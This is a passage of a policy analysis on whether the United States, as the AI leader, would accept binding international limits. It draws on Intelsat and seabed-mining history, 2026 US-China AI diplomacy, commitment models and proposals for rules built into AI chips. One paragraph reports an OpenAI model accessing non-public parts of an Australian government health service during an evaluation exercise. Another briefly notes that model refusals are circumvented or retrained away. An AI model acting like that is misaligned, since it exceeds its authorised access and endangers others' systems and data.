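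By early 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites. An American position paper from that February, printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, said that U.S. bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the satellite system's early years. The paper predicted that the Europeans would accept American control at first if they were assured that it would not be permanent.

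The result was Intelsat, which owned a worldwide satellite system and sold capacity on it. Members paid for the satellites and voted roughly in proportion to their expected use. The United States started with 61 per cent of the votes, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), states that joined later could have at most 17 per cent of the votes between them. Everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or just over 50 per cent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that the United States was guaranteed a majority, but it puts the starting share at 60.1 per cent, which could have fallen slightly below half.

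On fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the United States needed more than its own majority. It also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. But if a dispute over certain early decisions lasted more than sixty days, the extra support needed fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could win with those three countries and no Europeans.

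European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they did not have the technology. Comsat wanted to deal with them one at a time, but they improved their position by bargaining together. The Soviet Union objected at talks in Geneva in June 1964 that the voting shares were based on telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. It did not join, and set up a much smaller system of its own in 1971.

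The United States had promised to negotiate permanent terms, which the members hoped would take effect by January 1970. The interim rules stayed in force until permanent terms replaced them, so delay suited the Americans. The new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended Comsat's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until its privatisation in 2001.

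The United States gave up its majority as promised, so of the four cases, this one best supports Ikenberry's theory. It needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and allow ground stations, and it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union that it could hardly win by imposing a system on everyone. But it held back its most valuable technology. Members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts, except those related to rockets. When France and West Germany later asked the United States to launch their Symphonie satellites, it agreed only on condition that they not use them commercially. This helped persuade European governments to build the Ariane rocket.

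### Intelsat as a model for an AI project

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI matching the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A few allies would start quickly under interim rules. Weighted votes would keep the United States in charge but require some allied support. The philosopher William MacAskill developed the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). His version would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes and ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. He wants this design to prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

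The comparison has some strengths. The United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. AI's larger potential gains could also make it easier to offer every member something worthwhile.

Its main weakness as a model for AI is that in 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and look forward to better ones. If a lead in AI grew instead, the leader would be stronger when the members renegotiated. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control. An AI version would therefore need to set the leader's later voting share in the first agreement, or at least an end date for the interim rules, though the leader might still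 leave.

Military use is a further difficulty. In 1964 the Pentagon considered sharing the commercial satellites, and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in a system half reserved for American military needs. The armed forces eventually built separate systems. AGI's military uses would be much harder to separate, since the same model might both design vaccines and plan cyberattacks. Forethought thinks a project limited to close allies could still work, though that would leave out China.

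### Mining the deep seabed, 1982 to 2026

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The largest known field lies between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's waters. In the 1970s, American companies and their foreign partners led in the technology for collecting the lumps.

Meanwhile, governments were negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its 1982 text barred anyone from mining the international seabed without a contract from a new body, the International Seabed Authority. A company would have to survey two sites and give up one, and it could be made to sell its technology to the Authority's own mining business. The text also limited production, to protect mines on land. President Reagan refused to sign, although he accepted most of the convention's rules on other uses of the sea. Congress had passed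 a law in 1980 that let American companies get licences from their own government until a treaty was in force.

The United States did not need the Authority's technology or money, so it had little to gain from these terms. Its lead also turned out to be worth little, as metal prices fell and the companies mostly lost interest.

Other states then changed the rules to meet most of the American objections, but got no binding commitment in return. Britain and West Germany had also refused to sign, and the Authority needed rich members to pay for it. A 1994 agreement dropped the compulsory sales of technology and the production limits. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. President Clinton's government signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention. A Senate committee approved both in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never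 voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators came out against ratification, just enough to block it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under the 1980 law, without going through the Authority. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary. The government later certified its exploration application, a step before granting a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a legal challenge on 30 September, on the ground that officials had not published the documents the law required. In November the company said it expected a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed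 Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Other companies are following. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of the same process in June (Schuler 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). The Trump administration has also awarded exploration leases for deep-sea mining, but these cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

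The American government argues that it never joined the treaty and so does not need the Authority's permission. Many members reply that no state may claim the international seabed for itself. These members may have some practical influence, because The Metals Company planned to use a Swiss-based contractor's ship and a smelter in Japan, and both countries belong to the treaty. The Authority's rules have been in force since 1994, but no large company has yet tested them by mining without its permission.

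### What the four cases have in common

| Case | How long the leader expected to lead | What it needed from others | Could others check compliance? | Did it accept limits? | How long the rules lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | As long as Congress paid | An end to their building too | Mostly | Yes | 1922 to 1936 |
| Atomic bombs | 4 to 20 years | Little, in most officials' view | Only with intrusive inspection | Offered to, in the last stage | Never began |
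| Satellites | A few years | Ground stations and frequencies | Yes | Yes, more from 1973 | Interim terms to 1973, later terms to 2001 |
| Seabed mining | Unclear | Little, except undisputed rights to a site | Yes | No | Since 1994, without the United States |

Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a general pattern. The United States led in all four, so they may reveal more about American politics than about technological leads. They also leave out technologies for which nobody seriously proposed limits, and leaders may be least willing to accept limits on those. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even their detailed history is in some sense a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

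Expecting a short lead seems to make a leader more willing to accept rules. The satellite negotiators said almost exactly this in private. In the atomic case, officials within one government favoured more sharing if they expected the monopoly to be brief. But their preferences may have shaped their expectations. Groves wanted to keep the bomb, which gave him a reason to believe that nobody else could build one soon. The seabed case doesn't fit the pattern well, since the United States refused the rules when its companies were ahead and kept refusing after they had lost interest.

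A need for partners fits all four cases better. But this explanation is easy to invent afterwards, because one can always say that a leader that signed must have needed something. To avoid this, one would have to list beforehand what the leader could not get alone. This could have been done in the satellite case, because American officials knew in advance that they would need ground stations abroad. In the atomic case, the United States needed Soviet cooperation to prevent an arms race, but most of its officials were not worried enough about a race to concede much for that cooperation. So a leader's decision probably depends on what it thinks it needs, which other states can sometimes influence.

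Verification helped the naval treaty last, but it does not give a leading state a reason to sign. A mining ship is at least as easy to watch as a battleship, and the United States still refused the seabed rules. Verification was a serious obstacle in itself to controlling the atomic bomb, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would have seen more than Stalin was willing to show anyone.

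## Whether a prospective AI leader has a motive to bind itself

American officials accepted limits in 1964, when they expected to lead in satellites for only a few years and knew they needed ground stations abroad. The length of the lead and the need for others matter for AI too, as do whether partners could turn to a rival and whether rules would protect the leader from dangers it shares with everyone else.

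### How long the United States can expect to lead

The Trump administration talks as if the American lead will last. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A UN scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators, by contrast, say Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both sides have reasons to sound confident, so their statements are poor evidence of what either government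 privately expects.

American companies have about five times the computing power of Chinese companies, but have stayed only about seven months ahead on average since 2023. Abilities spread because researchers publish their methods, engineers change jobs, and Chinese companies buy or rent American chips. Open-weight releases then spread those abilities beyond China. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by August it ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of models, behind two of Anthropic's, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

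Companies can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It is hard to know how much this helped them. A company that relies on distillation can stay close to the leader but will struggle to overtake it, because it learns from what the leader has already built.

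A state could therefore lead for many years while keeping each new ability to itself for only a few months. If it expects to stay ahead, it has little use for rules that would protect it in decline. But it may still want rules about a particular ability, such as breaking into power grids, because it should expect its rival to have that ability within a year.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. According to the UN panel, the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a seven-month lead makes the leader's agents about two to three and a half times as capable. If AI sped up research so much that capacity doubled every month, which is far faster than the panel reported, the same lead would make them 128 times as capable. A government might therefore expect a decisive gap even if it didn't expect China to fall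 more months behind, though China's research might speed up too.

### What the leader needs from others

To make advanced AI, the United States relies on chips from Taiwan, chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. American companies are also building data centres in the Gulf because they need electricity, and they need foreign customers to help pay for AI development. Other states have less leverage over data, since companies train models largely on text that anyone can collect from the internet.

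These suppliers could in principle ask for limits on American AI in return, but they also depend on the United States for military protection, customers and parts of their own technology. Their leverage may shrink because Taiwan's main chipmaker is building factories in Arizona. They would do better to bargain together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

China also has leverage, because it refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, and within weeks the two governments agreed to a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027. China used its leverage to get relief from American tariffs and export restrictions. It did not get a limit on what the United States does with AI and, as far as is known, did not seek one.

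The main American response to these needs is Pax Silica, an initiative on supplies of chips, rare earths and other materials for AI. It started in December 2025 with seven countries, and 25 had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have signed, and Taiwan has endorsed the principles separately. Tanner and colleagues note that the declaration is non-binding. The United States has thus brought most of its important suppliers into one group without promising them any restraint in its own use of AI.

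In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026) signed a further agreement in San Francisco. The signatories will set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology, and the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

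The United States is also offering money. The plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, though Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the government will pay for and monitor them. A leader that can win cooperation with money has less reason to seek it by restraining itself.

### Whether partners could turn to China

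Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. It operates outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Caixin Global. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, bringing the total to 38.

Joining WAICO does not require a country to leave the American camp. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica. The State Department wanted to discourage countries from joining both, and by August it had drafted a letter to the 35 countries, including the United States, that had signed an American statement in June on AI's opportunities. In the draft, the department warned against "duplicative initiatives" and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web points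 out that the letter named neither China nor WAICO and that the department had not yet sent it.

Ikenberry would expect a leader facing this kind of competition to offer better terms. The draft letter asked partners to give up an alternative and offered no restraint in return. But many governments may not want restraint very much. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

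Like Western Europe in the 1940s, these governments seem more afraid of being left out than of being dominated. American officials could guarantee them access, which would limit the United States if officials could not withdraw the guarantee at will. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July 2026 that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI. A foreign hospital or bank choosing a supplier would reasonably worry about another embargo.

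China can reassure such buyers more easily, because they can keep a downloaded model whatever Beijing later decides. Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, according to Hugging Face figures reported by The Next Web, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. Chatham House gives Qwen nearly one billion in total, so the counting methods differ. Either figure suggests that a country unhappy with American terms has an alternative, at least for models a few months behind the best.

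### Dangers the leader shares with its rival

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the incident was embarrassing but manageable. A similar intrusion into a Chinese military network could look like an attack. The state with the most capable systems is the most likely to cause such an accident, so it has a selfish reason to want a quick way to explain itself.

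Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in September, and the United States kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's published text still uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

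By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared answers one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

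The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Afterwards Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's television interview. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a more general call from Xi for the two countries to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control.

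BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but other accounts do not confirm it. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

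The military understanding may not restrict the United States much. A Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though Trump ordered it updated in June. Neither government has defined a major military action or explained how the other could check compliance, but the understanding is still a promise about the leader's own weapons.

Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This is partly right, because a company with a seven-month lead can find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But staying ahead does nothing to prevent the leader's own accidents, and it may make them more likely if companies test their models less to move faster.

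### Which arrangements limit the United States

The United States has repeatedly rejected central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026, it and Paraguay cast the only votes in the UN General Assembly against appointing the scientific panel, which has no power over anyone and declined even to recommend policies. After the September agreement with China, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said on X that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) reports this remark in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and adds that the United States also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

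At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to press pool reports in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). EconoTimes instead reports that he opposed global regulation. If he objects only to global rules, he might still accept limits agreed with a few partners.

The American AI exports programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is the commercial side of this policy. It offers foreign buyers packages of American chips, models and software, with government help on financing. The table compares it with the other main arrangements.

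| Arrangement | Participants | What it does | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exports programme, July 2025 | US and foreign buyers | Promotes American AI packages | Nobody directly, though buyers may become dependent |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Non-binding cooperation on supplies | Mainly China |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Supports a pro-growth approach | Nobody |
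| WAICO, July 2026 | 38 by mid-August | Training and cooperation | Nobody so far |
| Draft letter, August 2026 | Addressed to the statement's signatories | Warns against similar groups | Partners, if sent |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Warnings of serious incidents | Both, slightly |
| Chip restrictions, November 2026 | US alone | Restricts chips and rented computing power | China and data centres elsewhere |
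| San Francisco declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Working groups on protecting technology | Mainly China, and possibly partners later |
| Military AI understanding, November 2026 | US and China | Keeps a human involved | Both, if they keep to it |

The United States has accepted limits on itself only in talks with China, its main rival, and not in its dealings with partners. After 1945 it did roughly the opposite, binding itself to its allies and containing the Soviet Union with ordinary power. Ikenberry's theory does not explain this reversal well. A simpler explanation is that China can do the United States serious harm with AI, while partners have so far signed what American officials wanted without asking for restraint. But most of these arrangements are less than a year old, and partners may start to ask for restraint as they come to depend on American models.

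### When companies hold the lead

The American companies that own the leading AI systems now take part in diplomacy. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7. The executives could describe their systems better than most of the ministers present, but had no power to commit the United States to anything.

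The US government has not yet given itself much power to bind AI companies. Under an order Trump signed in June, developers may voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so the government would still need a new law to keep a promise to other states about what companies release.

Sometimes a company wants more restraint than its government does. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In June, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Other states should put little trust in a company's promises about military use, because its government may penalise it for keeping them.

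Ikenberry's argument about decline may fit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic better than it fits the United States. The three companies have overtaken one another several times since 2023, so each has reason to expect that a competitor will soon have the best model. Carvalho and colleagues' models of world trade suggest that such frequent turnover makes lasting rules more attractive. A company might accept an inspection rule that applied to all three because the rule would protect it when it fell behind. It would still want Chinese companies to face the same rule, which only governments can arrange.

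China's government has more control over its companies than the US government has over American ones. The Financial Times, cited by Chatham House, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download their models' weights. Beijing could probably make its companies obey an agreement more easily than Washington could, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had done so.

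### Signing early or waiting

Some made-up numbers help show what the choice depends on. Suppose American companies build a system that can break into foreign power grids unaided. It is worth 10 points a month to the United States while nobody else has one. After seven months China has one too, and from then on the United States loses 5 points a month to attacks and precautions. The example covers five years, or 60 months.

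Without a ban, the United States gains 70 points and then loses 5 × 53 = 265, for a net of −195. A ban that both sides keep from the start leaves it at zero. The motive to accept a ban weakens as diffusion slows. If China took 20 months to catch up, the gains and losses would both be 200. With a lead longer than 20 months, the United States would do better without a ban.

But the United States would do best by using the system for seven months and then agreeing to a ban just as China caught up. It would keep the 70 points and avoid the 265. Signing early is better only if it raises the chance of a lasting ban by more than 70 ÷ 265, or about 26 percentage points. If China needed 15 months to catch up, the threshold would be 67 percentage points.

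Waiting would probably reduce the chance of a ban. After seven months of use, the American armed forces would have built units and plans around the system, and China would have less reason to believe they had given it up. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for early offers, though, because the United States proposed control while it had a monopoly and the Soviet Union refused.

A leader's motive to sign early also depends on what the rule forbids. If the exclusive use of an ability were worth only 1 point a month, an increase of less than 3 percentage points in the chance of a lasting rule would be enough to justify signing early. That may be why the two governments agreed on an incident channel. Neither gains much by hiding an accident, and both could lose a great deal if the other misread it.

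The best case for signing early is that the United States still needs foreign chips and customers, and its partners can still choose Chinese models that are only slightly worse. A binding guarantee of access would gain the United States more now than after partners had switched. The United States could also shape rules that will apply to Chinese systems within a year, in return for restraining its own systems for a few months.

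People who favour waiting can reply that the United States is getting most of what it wants without such promises. They can also argue that nobody yet knows which limits will matter, so an early rule might slow American companies without making anyone safer. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research organisation, advised him before the September summit to keep American leverage on technology rather than trade it for short-term stability.

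The case for waiting seems stronger for broad limits on how the United States may use AI, as long as partners ask for so little. It is weak for rules on accidents, where a few months' lead brings almost no benefit. A guarantee of access is the hardest to judge. The United States would gain by giving one if partners were prepared to switch to Chinese models, and their willingness to belong to both camps suggests that some are keeping that option open.

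### Whether the challenger has more reason to build institutions

China founded an AI organisation in 2026, while the United States asked international bodies to leave AI alone. In AI, institutions might appeal mainly to the state in second place, which would like to slow the leader down and needs friends more. The leader has not recently won a war and can get a good deal done through private companies, so it may have less reason to build them. American history since the 1940s is evidence against this being a general rule, because the United States built most of its institutions when it was far ahead.

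WAICO, however, looks more like a way for China to win followers than a way to restrain the United States. An organisation cannot bind a state that has not joined, and the United States is not among WAICO's 29 founders. Chatham House describes all of them as countries of the Global South, though they include Russia. The UN would be a better place to press for limits, because the United States is a member. China does support the UN's work on AI, so it may want both to win followers and to restrain the United States.

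China's offers support the same conclusion. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with several regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also promised better Chinese laws to keep AI safe and controllable, but China can change its own laws at any time. None of these promises limits what the Chinese army or Chinese companies may do. So the challenger has been keener than the leader to build an institution, but not noticeably keener to bind itself.

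Kastner, Pearson and Rector's argument about outside options fits this behaviour fairly well. China has less computing power than the United States and faces restrictions on the chips it can buy, so it gains when many countries use its models and support its positions. If that is the reason, its enthusiasm should fade as its position improves. The reported discussions about restricting downloads may be an early sign, since they took place as Chinese models approached the frontier. If Beijing does restrict downloads, future WAICO members will have to rely on its word for access to new models, as America's partners already rely on Washington's word.

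## Whether agreed rules could survive a decisive capability gap

A state usually keeps a rule if breaking it would hurt more than it helped. A decisive capability gap gives the leader more to gain from breaking the rule and leaves other states less able to punish it. In the earlier worked example on timing, such a leader gained about 19 points by leaving the agreement, even when it had the best terms the weaker side would accept. No state has ever had such a lead in AI, so the evidence is mostly models, technical proposals and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

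*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, which the paper calls "trampling". Patell and Guest argue that this would serve American interests, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected trampling might attack while it still could, and the war would hurt the United States badly even if it won. But a leader could keep a promise not to trample and still dictate trade terms or cut off an ally's access to AI models, which are the dangers that worry middle powers most.

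### Why a promise made today may not convince

A promise by the United States has to hold in a future where the country is much stronger than it is now, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A trillion-dollar fine would frighten any government today. If powerful AI made the American economy ten times larger, the same fine would be a tenth as large relative to the economy, while the gain from dominating everyone else might be enormous. Good behaviour now is also weak evidence of how the United States would act then, because other states can still resist it today.

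The type-shift problem is that the people in charge can change, and so can the aims of those who stay. Suppose that attacking now would leave China 20 points worse off, and that being trampled later would leave it 100 points worse off. In Patell and Guest's model, China would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of the current American government, or a later one, turning aggressive, even if it were certain that the current government meant its promise. Ikenberry's worry about a polarised democracy is a milder form of the same problem. No government has ever held the kind of power a decisive gap would give, so rivals may assume the worst.

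### Penalties, payments and deposits

To see which signals work in the model, suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 points by dominating its rivals, and a restrained one would gain nothing. Either government would lose 20 points if a rival attacked.

A state ties its hands when it accepts a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. Public promises work this way because breaking them damages the state's reputation. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking its promise once it is dominant. If the penalty is 60, it can make the promise, wait, break it and still come out 40 ahead. A penalty of 100 or more would stop it. Rivals would then not need to know which kind of government they faced, since both kinds would behave alike. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise if doing so made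 their country supreme, and foreign governments would have few ways left to retaliate. Patell and Guest think the damage to America's reputation would still matter, though probably not enough by itself.

A state pays a sunk cost at once, whatever it does later. Suppose the United States gave 50 points to a global health fund to show goodwill. A restrained government would not pay that much to avoid an attack, because it would lose only 20 from the attack. An aggressive government would pay up to 120, because it would avoid that loss and later gain 100 from dominance. In this model, a very large gift should make a rival more suspicious. Instalment costs, such as yearly payments to the same fund, also fail because the state owes them whether or not it keeps its promise.

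Reducible costs are more promising. The state pays first and gets the money back if it keeps its promise, as a tenant does with a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the United States broke its promise. But if the assets were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until it had them back and then break the promise.

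AI chips might avoid this difficulty. The United States could keep many of them abroad indefinitely and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the rules. The data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf already slightly resemble this arrangement, but the Gulf states would make poor trustees because they depend on American military protection.

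The deposit would also have to be large enough to matter to a much richer country, and few legislatures would approve that. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful, but the threat of losing them seems unlikely to deter a government set on dominance. Such a government might also take the deposit back by force, though it would have to strike the trustee and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking only one of them.

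### Guarantees that remove the option

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes trampling impossible or nearly so. The United States might build AI systems that could not design new weapons or mount devastating cyberattacks, or systems that could but would always refuse. If rivals were sure of either, the power-shift and type-shift problems would disappear, because a later government could not trample them even if it wanted to.

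Developers cannot yet build such a guarantee. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A rival would need to check every powerful model it knew about and be confident that no secret ones existed. Even a model that helped only with ordinary research, such as materials science, might produce results that could be used to make a weapon. A model that refused to build weapons might also help build a successor that would. Developers could try to make each model pass its limits on to the next, but they would then struggle to correct a mistake in those limits.

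Some of the more speculative proposals build the limit into the weapon itself. An "active shield" would work only in response to an attack. It would need a reliable way of detecting attacks, and both its owner and its enemies would have reason to fool the detection system. Geographical limits are simpler because the weapon would only have to track its own location. A missile, for example, could disable itself if it crossed into a rival's airspace. With either kind of limit, the restricted weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal, or a rival would worry about the unrestricted ones.

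Another possibility is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest cite as a precedent the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty depended on states being willing to apply it. Iran was also a much easier target than a dominant United States would be.

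### What Congress and AI developers could do now

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The government could make any change to that clause public. The clause would do more to signal intentions than to prevent violations. A developer that insisted on it might also lose its government contracts under Trump's June order against companies that restrict official use.

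Other proposals would limit what the executive can keep from Congress. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can restrict information about some of them to a few senior members and staff of congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest removing this power for weapons derived from AI. For covert operations, the president can limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, or give none and explain "in a timely fashion" afterwards. Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline.

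Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A law with that wording might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

These measures would make it harder for a president to act alone and in secret. But they would restrain the country only if enough members of Congress wanted the promise kept, as with the English Parliament and its lenders. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close.

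### When rivals are unsure

Patell and Guest think it would take a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs to make restraint credible to a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it to trample others. But they consider such certainty unrealistic. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it that way.

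In the earlier example, China attacked if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get one. It would then hold back even if it thought an American government with that advantage was 75 per cent likely to trample it, because the overall chance would be just under 19 per cent. This close to the threshold, modest reassurance could determine whether China attacked, and it might need to last only until China caught up.

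However, the finding is about preventing a war, and a promise that prevents a war may not restrain anyone afterwards. China might hold back from attacking because it doubted that a decisive gap would ever open, and the gap might then open anyway. The uncertainty also helps middle powers less, because they could not credibly threaten to attack first and so the United States has no similar reason to reassure them.

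### Rules built into AI chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building some of the rules into hardware. A small extra processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would check what the chip was doing. In one version, it would only report, so that states could prove to one another that they were following agreed rules. In the other, it would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size before it had passed safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if all, or a large share, of a group of major states had signed them electronically.

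Enforced rules come closer to binding a leader than anything in an ordinary treaty, because no government could rewrite them by itself. A government could still leave gradually by making chips without the extra processor, but other states might notice in time to react. The greatest danger is that a state might find a hidden flaw and remove the limits on its own chips. Other states' chips would still be restricted, so the rules would help to create a decisive gap.

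Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because once one side cheated the other could immediately do the same. That is a good argument when the two sides are close, but after a decisive gap has opened, the weaker side can abandon the rules immediately and still be far behind.

Their own model supports this doubt. Suppose that keeping the balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. A race also has a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A state that breaks the agreement can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning, so it should stay as long as that chance is below 74 per cent. A leader that was 95 per cent sure of winning would expect about 1.28 from leaving, and would stay only if it put the chance of catastrophe at about 30 per cent or more.

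The proposal also assumes extensive verification. An international body would watch the factories, track the chips and take some apart at random. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. Governments would also need a design that none of them suspected of having a back door.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the most feasible hardware mechanisms mainly monitor chips or support administrative controls. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are still in research and development. They include on-chip meters, hardware off-switches and proofs of how a company trained a model.

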